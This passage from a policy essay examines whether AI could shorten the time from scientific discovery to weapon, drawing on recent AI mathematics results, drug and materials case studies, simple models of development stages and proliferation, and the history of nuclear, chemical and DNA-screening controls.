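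If AI companies share records like these, outsiders may be able to date the start of a hidden weapons programme more accurately. Governments and United Nations panels have usually pieced such programmes together from recovered hardware and public sources, often years later, but an AI company can notice the engineering while it is happening.

All six conventional cases concern known mechanisms, such as rockets, drones and radar jamming. The users were later builders, trying to build or counter things that others had already shown to work, so their experience is weak evidence of how AI would affect the years between a discovery and the first proof that a weapon is possible. It does suggest that AI could help produce control software sooner for a weapon based on a new mechanism, since that software would raise many of the same problems. The simulation tests of flight software also suggest this.

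Two of the biological cases are slightly closer to new mechanisms because the researchers used Claude in work on new molecules, largely with stated medical aims. Anthropic describes only computer work in both cases. Peaceful research provides better evidence on new ideas, because people publish their dates and failures.

### Mathematical proofs

In 2026 AI solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In September the company announced that a model had proved that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time in three dimensions. The effort began on 1 September, a week before the announcement, according to Axios'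 *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). But the announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, so the proof may rest on more than a week's work.

Mathematicians can now check a proof very quickly if it is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version was ready the next day. The company published both eight days later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

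On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was made with Claude and consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). One independent program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

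Finding the proof took much longer than checking it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites an account in which Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October after trying about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9 percent, counting problems that the model solved only in part. About 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 others. A success rate of 9 percent is excellent when each attempt takes a few hours of computing and a program can identify the correct answers, but it would be much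 less useful if each attempt needed a new factory.

OpenAI's October release also included a theoretical physics result on the mathematical basis of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026), the mathematics and computer science results had passed the Lean check, but experts were still reviewing the physics result. Yang adds that the computer science result, which refuted a long-held assumption about how slow certain calculations must be, will need much more research before it has practical uses.

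In tests of AI research, agents handled engineering well but did poorly at new ideas. The proofs are evidence that these tests may understate what AI can do, because proving the local smoothing conjecture took new ideas as well as calculation. A missing idea like the one that delayed the hydrogen bomb might therefore come sooner with AI than the tests suggest. But a weapon designer rarely has a statement as exact as a conjecture to prove, and the accuracy of calculations about a physical device depends on the measurements behind them.

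### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), says AI identified the protein the drug acts on and helped design the molecule, and calls the mechanism new. This makes the drug more comparable to a weapon based on a new mechanism than the six conventional-weapons cases are.

New drugs usually go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 tests for signs of a benefit in a modest number of patients, and Phase 3 tests the benefit in a larger group. The economist Joseph DiMasi and two colleagues estimated in 2016 that drugs take about eight years on average from the first human trial to approval. The table compares their averages with rentosertib's dates. For the table's first stage, rentosertib's figure comes from Insilico, and the usual time is only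 a rough guide.

| Stage | Rentosertib | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target to naming a drug candidate | About 1.5 years | Several years |
| Start of Phase 2 to start of Phase 3 | 3.4 years (April 2023 to September 2026) | 2.5 years |
| Start of Phase 3 to approval | 3–4 years, if the trial succeeds | 3.9 years |

AI seems to have shortened the first stage considerably, but the later stages have taken about as long as usual or longer. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that patients in the Phase 2 trials would take the drug for 12 weeks, yet the Chinese trial started in April 2023 and its main results, which were promising, came only in late 2024. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than before treatment, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances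 AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*.

Almost two more years passed before Insilico dosed the first Phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026. The company had to plan and pay for a trial of about 320 patients, each of whom will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Better software might help find patients sooner, but it cannot shorten the treatment period. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well.

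One drug is too little evidence to judge how AI affects drug development in general, and this one attracted attention because it got so far. A company with more money might have started Phase 3 earlier, and regulators might have accepted a shorter trial for a disease that kills more quickly. But even if AI had eliminated the first stage, approval would have come only about a year and a half sooner.

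### Predicted materials

In November 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced that its AI had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, which it compared to about 800 years' worth of knowledge. They included 528 materials that might improve rechargeable batteries. The company released the structures of the 380,000 crystals it thought had the best chance of being made.

According to a Google DeepMind presentation (2024) the following October, laboratories had made only 736 of the released structures, or about one in 500. Other researchers had made some of these independently of the predictions. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many have been used in products. The number is probably very small, since a useful material also has to perform well, last and be cheap enough to manufacture.

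Making a predicted material is slow partly because its structure does not reveal how to produce it. MIT (2026) described the search for a method as a "time-intensive process of trial and error" when it introduced an AI model that suggests production routes. Models of this kind can wrongly predict that a laboratory can make a material, and chemists then spend time trying to make it. Materials predicted for a specific purpose also have to be made and tested. In *Thermodynamically stable hydride superconductors in GNoME database*, Sanna, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) searched DeepMind's predictions for superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. They found candidates, but still needed experiments to confirm both the structures and the superconductivity.

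Robots can speed up some of the physical work. Researchers at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, according to Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*. Other chemists later disputed how many of the 41 were new. If the count is roughly right, one laboratory working at that rate could still need centuries to make 380,000 structures, though many laboratories could share the work and most of the structures may not be worth making.

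### Where AI saved time and where it did not

AI saved the most time in work where a computer could both produce an answer and check it. A proof is finished once the check succeeds, but a predicted crystal or drug still has to be tested physically, and AI can add candidates without making those tests any faster. This difference matters in several models of faster research.

The A-Lab is a partial exception because its experiments are small, similar and quick to measure, so robots can repeat them around the clock. A trial that follows patients for a year lacks these advantages, as does building a plant to supply an army. It therefore seems better to sort physical stages by how long each attempt takes than to assume that AI can speed up only computer work.

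Paperwork is another exception, since it is neither research nor manufacturing but AI can still speed it up. The torpedo proposal and the grant applications belong to the funding stage, where a better proposal written in less time could lead to an earlier decision. But the American government took about three years to commit to building the atomic bomb, and slow drafting was at most a minor cause.

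Testing would probably delay a weapon less than trials delay a drug. Regulators require evidence that a drug is safe and effective, while a government at war can accept a weapon that often fails or endangers its own troops. Governments used both chlorine and the uranium bomb after little or no testing of the complete weapon. But some weapons need slow tests. The American biological weapons programme was still running large field trials 22 years after it began.

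## Models and forecasts of faster weapons research

If AI made research ten times faster, how much sooner a weapon would arrive would depend on how much of the time from discovery to weapon was research, and on whether the other stages sped up too. The total time is the sum of the time each stage takes, and much of the disagreement among forecasters is about how long those stages would be.

### Adding up the stages

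If stages run one after another, the new interval is the sum of each stage's time divided by its speed-up:

new interval = t1/s1 + t2/s2 + ...

Here t is the number of years a stage originally took, and s is how many times faster it now runs. Computer scientists use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run when only part of it speeds up.

The fission bomb took about 3.6 years to go from discovery to the full project, then about 3 years to build. If the first stage had run ten times faster and the second 1.2 times faster, the total would have been 3.6/10 + 3/1.2, or about 2.9 years instead of 6.6.

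| Speed-up before the full project | Speed-up of building | New interval (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.6 |
| 10 times | None | 3.4 |
| 100 times | None | 3.0 |
| 10 times | 1.2 times | 2.9 |
| 100 times | 1.2 times | 2.5 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 0.7 |

If building does not speed up, the interval cannot fall below 3 years, however fast the research becomes. The gains from faster research also shrink quickly. Raising research speed from 10 to 100 times the original saves about four months, less than the six months saved by raising building speed from 1.2 to 1.5 times the original.

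Even the tenfold figure is too high for fission, because scientists spent much of the first stage trying to persuade governments. If half of the 3.6 years was spent waiting for decisions that AI would not have sped up, the interval would be about 4.5 years, not 2.9. The actual share spent waiting is unknown, and better evidence might also have led governments to decide sooner.

The same two speed-ups would have saved more time on the hydrogen bomb. About 5.7 years passed between the first fission test and the March 1951 report that set out a workable design, and another 3 before the tests of spring 1954. They would reduce those 8.7 years to about 3.1. But this assumes that AI would have found the missing idea in a tenth of the time, and the calculation provides no evidence for that. The calculation is almost useless for chlorine, because there was no project to speed up for about 140 of the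 141 years.

### Overlap, substitution and automated industry

Stages of weapons development overlap, so adding up their durations can exaggerate the benefit of speeding up one task. Finishing the uranium bomb's design earlier, for example, would not have produced the bomb sooner, because the uranium was not yet ready.

Overlap can also make the benefit larger than the sum suggests. The Manhattan Project's leaders saved time by skipping pilot plants and building full-size factories before they knew the processes would work. With more reliable calculations, a government might take that risk earlier or more often.

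The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks, but research can change the list. Frisch and Peierls's estimate reduced the expected size of the uranium factories without making anyone build faster. Compact industrial lasers had a similar effect on laser weapons. If researchers find a common material that can replace a scarce one, a stage that took years may become shorter or disappear. The three-year minimum for fission therefore applies to the methods of the 1940s, not to weapons in general.

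Automated industry would speed up building directly. If robots could build and run plants ten times faster, the fission interval would fall to about eight months. Building the robots and their factories would add a stage, however, unless they already existed for other purposes. Germany had this kind of advantage in 1914 because its dye industry could already make chlorine in quantity. A country with a large, flexible and automated industry might have the same advantage for many more kinds of weapon.

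### Speed and access

Arguments about AI and weapons often conflate three changes. Faster discovery means scientists find new mechanisms sooner, so the interval between discovery and weapon starts earlier but is no shorter. Faster development shortens that interval. Wider access means more states, groups or individuals can make a weapon, which can happen even if the first builder takes as long as before.

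The three can occur separately. The stolen American design gave the Soviet Union access to knowledge without making its programme faster than the American one. An AI that only the largest governments could afford might speed up their weapons research without helping anyone else.

### A century of research in a decade

The boldest forecasts are about the pace of discovery. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that AI could compress decades of research into a few years, and that new weapons could arrive faster than safeguards against them. It quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. A Microsoft executive has similarly predicted 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials within 25 years. Both forecasts imply progress about ten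 times as fast.

Making science ten times faster would make weapons development ten times faster only if the later stages sped up as much. Amodei's forecast includes medicine, so he evidently expects some of those stages to speed up. The drug rentosertib is evidence against this so far, because AI shortened the search for the molecule but not the trials. However, AI has recently proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, which makes a tenfold speed-up more plausible in fields where a computer can check the result.

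80,000 Hours is mainly worried about speed. It thinks large companies and governments are more likely than rogue states or terrorists to control such powerful AI, though it acknowledges that others might steal a model, bypass its safeguards or use an openly released one.

### Defence plans that fall behind science

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers connected with Los Alamos, compare how fast a country develops its defences with how fast science gives its adversaries new options. Planners have relied on the two keeping roughly the same pace. The United States began building the first of its new ballistic-missile submarines in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. If AI speeds up science but not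 the development of defences, such plans may be out of date before the equipment arrives.

As evidence, they list three advances that an analyst in 2010 or 2015 would have expected much later.

| Advance | Earlier pace | When the earlier pace would have got there |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the shapes of the hardest proteins almost as well as experiments can | Accuracy rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016 | 2070s |
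| Simulating weather 45,000 times faster than conventional methods | Computing speed doubled every 18 months | 2045 |
| Finding nearly 400,000 new stable materials | About 2,500 a year | After more than a century |

All three results come from computation, and the last is the weakest because laboratories are known to have made only a small fraction of the predicted materials. The table is therefore better evidence of faster discovery than of faster development.

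Generous and colleagues also suggest why AI might find ideas that people miss. They cite a study by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, which found that important materials discoveries were slowed when the researchers who knew the different parts were several acquaintances apart. The slowdown was more than 50 percent on average, and in some cases more than a decade. An AI model trained on both literatures does not depend on researchers knowing each other. Such a model might have picked up Ruhlig's 1938 fusion result, which nobody cited.

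Their most original argument is that AI agents could make it worthwhile for a government to try very unlikely ideas on problems whose answers are cheap to check. They imagine half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, looking for a new way to break codes. A very efficient team might have one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Each attempt would cost less than a dollar, so the agents would be worth using even if each of their ideas were a million times less likely to succeed.

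Making many attempts works only if failures are easy to recognise. Code-breaking fits well, because a computer can test a proposed method. Another proposed example, finding new ways to identify underwater vehicles, fits less well, because a method that looks good in a simulation still has to work at sea. A thousand attempts may also contain far fewer than a thousand different ideas. In Epoch AI's experiment, the models repeated nearly identical training runs.

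The image of two clocks leaves out the time an adversary needs to put a discovery to use. A country that discovers a way to find submarines must still pay for the equipment, produce it and train crews, and its factories may be no faster than American ones. The danger is greatest when an attack consists mostly of software or uses equipment that the attacker already has.

As of late 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. This does little to reassure them, because another country would keep such a breakthrough secret. They want the national laboratories to run large numbers of AI agents on military problems to see what adversaries might find. Their own laboratory would benefit from the spending this would require, but they are right that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents would discover.

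### A model of secret nuclear programmes

For nuclear weapons, the slow stage is making the material. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, build this limit into a model of a race between technologies that help a state develop a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. Each side has a score, and the difference is the relative advantage index:

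index(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P, the score for secret development, starts at 20. D, the score for detection, starts at 50, so detection is ahead at first. P then follows an S-shaped curve, in which g is its growth rate and t is the number of years:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The curve levels off at 120 because, in the model, AI shortens design work quickly but cannot remove the limits set by physics and the flow of material. Detection rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments have usually improved detection after a crisis. The others are more likely to notice a programme when the index is lower.

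Secret development overtakes detection after a little more than six years at the slowest growth rate and after about one year at the fastest. Allison and Herzog assume that states together begin an average of one secret attempt every 20 years, and calculate how many would go undetected in a decade. They then test the effects of a large early investment in detection and of opportunism, in which states begin up to four times as many attempts once secret development is far ahead of detection.

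| AI progress (doubling time) | Basic case | More detection | Opportunism | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (36 months) | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive (25 months) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative (7 months) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk when AI progress is slow and makes almost no difference when it is very fast, unless the model includes opportunism. Allison and Herzog conclude that when progress is very fast, governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

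The largest number in the table, 1.44 undetected attempts in a decade, depends more on an assumption about politics than on technology. With 0.05 attempts a year and a minimum detection chance of 10 percent, the model can produce at most 0.45 undetected attempts in a decade, and the transformative case already reaches 0.40 without opportunism. The increase to 1.44 comes from assuming that more states would try. Allison and Herzog chose the size of that increase because it seemed plausible and did not base it on any precedent.

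The paper presents the model as a way to organise thinking and not as a forecast, which is wise because nobody has measured either score. The model's seven-month doubling time comes from trends in AI, and there is no evidence that the ability to hide a nuclear programme grows at the same rate. One of the sensitivity results also looks wrong. The paper states that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest cases, but its equations give a reduction of about 6 percent.

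The model also leaves out building time. In it, a secret attempt is either detected or not, and the ceiling of 120 limits how well a state can hide its work, not how long the work takes. The model is therefore weak evidence for any particular minimum interval. The Manhattan Project is better evidence, since its plants took most of the money and probably most of the time after 1942.

### Institutions that set the pace

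Organisations, as well as factories, can slow progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon it transforms society. They criticise predictions of a century's progress in a few years for ignoring the organisations and regulators that the progress has to pass through. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which would limit the argument about easily checked work to part of research.

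They are just as critical of people who find a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials delay new drugs, they ask whether the trials could be faster. The speed-up of a slow stage in the formula should therefore not be treated as fixed. This is encouraging for medicine but less so for weapons, because a government in a hurry can also look for ways to speed up its own testing and production.

Governments at war have often found ways around institutional delays, as Britain did with chlorine and the United States did with the fission bomb. Peacetime medicine, with its regulators and lawsuits, is therefore probably a poor guide to how long institutions would delay a weapon that leaders badly wanted, though it may be a better guide for the many weapons that nobody wants urgently.

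*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that in fields where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Anthropic found weapons engineers in Yemen and Russia using Claude without such a delay, but they were small teams writing software. An army that has to retrain its troops and replace its equipment will be slower.

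*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses the history of electricity to predict how a general-purpose technology, one with many uses across the economy, changes military power. Armies took decades to absorb electricity. The key inventions date from the 1870s and 1880s, and electricity played a notable part in the First World War, but its military uses were still spreading between the wars. Being first with one application did not help Russia much. It pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to make full use of the technology, and its output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

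Ding and Dafoe expect AI to affect armed forces broadly and slowly, and to favour countries with a strong AI industry. AI may spread faster than electricity did, since people can run it on computers and networks they already own, whereas factories needed new wiring and motors to use electricity. The comparison with electricity holds better for production, where AI has to work through machines that somebody must design, buy and install.

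Experts who advise governments also expect gradual change. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year interviewing and surveying specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons about the next five to ten years. They expect AI to help existing nuclear programmes more than it creates new ones, which they summarise as "efficiency, not accessibility". They expect some biological weapons work to become more efficient while old obstacles remain, and they expect only small gains for chemical weapons. They stress that greater capability does not lead to a weapon unless somebody intends to make one.

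Bajema and Zarka relied on expert opinion because there are few historical cases of AI in weapons programmes. But experts have recently overestimated how much AI helps novices in the laboratory and underestimated how well AI agents do engineering.

### How long small groups have to wait

Wider access to weapons needs a different model, because it concerns the gap between the first builders and everyone else. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) starts from the observation that new technology is expensive at first and gets cheaper. At its peak, the American atomic bomb programme employed about one in every thousand of the country's workers, and only states have ever built nuclear weapons.

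In his model, large organisations can use a new capability at once, and small groups have to wait T years. The number of capabilities grows by a fraction g each year. A share s of them is useful for defence and a share o for attack. If large organisations only defend and small groups only attack, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is:

(s/o) × (1 + g)^T

Faster science raises the growth rate g, which improves the ratio of defenders' capabilities to attackers' because small groups fall further behind. If the two shares are equal and the delay is 20 years, defenders have 1.8 times as many capabilities as attackers with growth of 3 percent a year, and 3.2 times as many with growth of 6 percent.

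AI could weaken this protection by giving small groups a fraction x of the newer capabilities early. The ratio then becomes:

(s/o) ÷ [(1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x]

If AI opens up half of the new capabilities, the defenders' advantage falls from 1.8 to 1.3 at 3 percent growth, and from 3.2 to 1.5 at 6 percent. Faster science still raises the advantage, but when the shares are equal it can never exceed 1/x, which here is 2. An AI that doubled the pace of science from 3 to 6 percent and also opened up half of the new capabilities would therefore reduce the defenders' advantage from 1.8 to 1.5.

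The model assumes that only small groups attack, which fits poorly with most of the history of weapons. Governments built every usable weapon in the dated histories, and at a faster pace a large attacker gets new capabilities as early as a large defender does. The model also treats all capabilities as equal, although one very destructive weapon could outweigh a hundred modest defences. It is most useful for terrorism, which Clancy was mainly considering.

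He worries most there about biology, where the main obstacle has been skill rather than access to materials, so advice from AI might remove more of it. He cites a forecasting tournament for the size of the risk. After debating with each other, forecasters with good records on short-term questions estimated a 1.5 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. Specialists estimated 8 percent, and the roughly fivefold gap suggests how uncertain the risk is. Only 14 biosecurity specialists took part, and both groups answered before most of the recent progress in AI.

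### A discovery without the usual bottlenecks

All these models assume that something other than knowledge slows weapons development. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if nothing did. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His "easy nukes" thought experiment imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make.

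He hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point gain capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it first becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. In the stage formula, a black ball is a discovery whose building stage takes almost no time. Everyone could then have the weapon soon after the first person did, so the difference between speed and access would disappear.

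History cannot settle whether such a discovery exists. None of the 13 mechanisms in the Kaplan–Meier calculation gave small groups the power to destroy a civilisation with ordinary materials, but even if they were a random sample, the true share could be as high as about 20 percent. The sample is also biased, because a civilisation destroyed by such a discovery could not have compiled the list. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than caution.

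The economist Robin Hanson objects in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, poison or germs. He also warns against basing policy on very unlikely extreme cases. The missing trend is good evidence against the claim that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, which requires only one exceptional discovery.

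Faster research would bring such a discovery sooner, if there is one to make. If the chance of drawing a black ball were 1 percent per century at the old pace, a tenfold speed-up would make it 1 percent per decade. But defensive discoveries would also come sooner. Clancy points out that if science first creates a danger and later removes it, speeding up both shortens the dangerous period. This helps little if the danger does its damage within days and the defence takes years to manufacture.

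Bostrom says that a general ability to handle black balls would require constant worldwide surveillance, in some cases already in place before the discovery. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that such surveillance would help even if a black ball exists. Less drastic policies, such as restricting materials or equipment, would not work in Bostrom's extreme case, because the weapon would need nothing scarce. They can work only for weapons that still have a physical bottleneck, as every usable weapon in the dated histories did.

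## What controls on materials, knowledge and AI have achieved

Governments and scientists have tried to slow weapons development at most of the bottlenecks by restricting materials, equipment, published knowledge and the movement of skilled people. It is hard to tell how well these restrictions worked, because when a country does not build a weapon, they may have stopped it or its leaders may never have wanted the weapon enough.

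### Nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards apply to producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, the stage that took most of the Manhattan Project's money. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that none is missing. Inspectors cannot stop a state from building a bomb, but they can warn other governments, and the plants take so long to build and run that the warning may come in time for those governments to act.

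In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine have them. The difference is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because Kennedy was voicing a worry and had no method for estimating the number.

The 17 programmes that Hymans compared are more informative. Three of the ten that began in or after 1970 succeeded. Pakistan and South Africa built their bombs outside the treaty, and North Korea first tested a bomb three years after announcing its withdrawal. The other seven states had not succeeded, and all except Brazil belonged to the treaty for at least part of their programmes. Safeguards may have held those six back. But a state confident of getting a bomb had a good reason not to join, and several of the six also had weak industries or badly managed projects.

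Iraq was the worst failure of nuclear inspections. It worked on a bomb for most of the 1980s while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the sites it had declared. They learned how large the secret programme was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's members approved a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared work, but each state can choose whether to accept it.

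### Chemical stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans possession of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks in front of international inspectors. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, completing the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes declared by eight countries. This was 26 years after the convention came into force and 11 years after its final deadline. By comparison, Germany took five to eight years to get from discovering nerve agents to having a weapon.

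Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could count only the stocks that governments declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but international investigators held its government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017. The following year, someone poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed the Russian state.

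The convention was only partly responsible for the destruction of chemical weapons. The US Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the convention existed. Armies with nuclear weapons and accurate bombs had little use for gas, so gas was probably easier to ban than a weapon they still valued.

### Export controls

Suppliers of sensitive equipment have usually agreed on export controls after a failure. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, formed in 1985 after Iraq had used gas against Iran. Both groups keep common lists of goods that need an export licence.

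Controls have a mixed record. Iraq bought advanced equipment from Western firms throughout the 1980s. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea for more than a decade. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipment bound for Libya, which renounced its nuclear programme that December. The seizure may have persuaded Libya to do so, but it was already negotiating with Britain and the United States and had made little progress in 33 years.

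Controls on equipment seem to delay a determined state more often than they stop it. When the United States refused to sell India one of its more powerful supercomputers in the late 1980s, Indian engineers built their own within a few years. The delay is longest when few firms make the item and the buyer lacks the skill to copy it. AI could shorten the delay by supplying some of that skill, but not the workshops needed to make the item.

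### Screening orders for DNA

Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a request matches a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) describe DNA synthesis as the key point for preventing misuse, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material.

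American rules on nucleic acid screening developed slowly. Researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactions. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s. The government issued guidance in 2010, the first by any national government according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, but it was voluntary. In 2024, a federal framework first directed government-funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened.

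In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement DNA screening policy within 90 days, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls it workable and much stricter. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that a government agency has tested, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus experiment.

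Its main weakness is its scope, because it depends on federal money. An estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers that screen also have to compete with suppliers that avoid the cost, which helps explain why the industry wants a law. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers joined the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in an open letter asking for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Two bipartisan bills were before Congress in November.

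| Place | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Binding on recipients of federal life-science funding, in full from October 2027 |
| European Union | Proposed law for all sellers, with penalties of up to 5 percent of global revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
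| China | No national rules, though its largest suppliers say they follow the industry's standard |

The United States buys 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think that rules for the whole American market could cover roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would comply to keep their American customers.

It is unknown whether screening has ever stopped an attack. Attacks with disease were very rare before screening began, so their absence since then is weak evidence that it works. Screening also relies heavily on lists of known threats, which would be insufficient if new organisms became easy to design, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. In 2025 researchers reported that screening tools did not reliably recognise some AI-designed variants of known proteins. Developers then improved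 the tools. This is mildly encouraging, since the people who found the gap wanted to close it, but it also means that screening needs constant maintenance.

### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

Physicists tried to restrict knowledge of fission before any government asked them to. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the attempt from private papers and interviews. Szilard had suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries should share dangerous results only with one another. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work on fission, that a cable might follow if physicists in New York agreed on secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's group reported in March that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

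By then Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia University. Fermi had first responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!", but he gave way to the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a general scheme in which physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

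Most of the people they approached agreed. A rival group in Washington promised to withhold its results, and two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, pledged their support. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy was possible but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cooperate.

Weart gives several reasons why Joliot refused. Joliot believed in open science, and like Bohr and Fermi he thought a bomb was many years away. He doubted that everyone would honour a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees with no standing. If he kept quiet while others published, he might lose the credit and with it the money to develop nuclear power. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of 1945, gives a simpler explanation, which is that *Physical Review* had already published an American letter submitted before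 everyone had joined. The two accounts are compatible, since a leak would have confirmed Joliot's doubts.

The scheme "largely collapsed" after his refusal, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, and open publication continued for about another year. In April 1939 the French group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Two days later the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German army about a possible nuclear explosive. In April 1940, with Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed, and this time most physicists complied.

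The second attempt came late but covered important results. Weart lists the discoveries that together made the bomb possible. Physicists had published all those made up to March 1939, but they withheld those from the spring of 1940, including the two that led to the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

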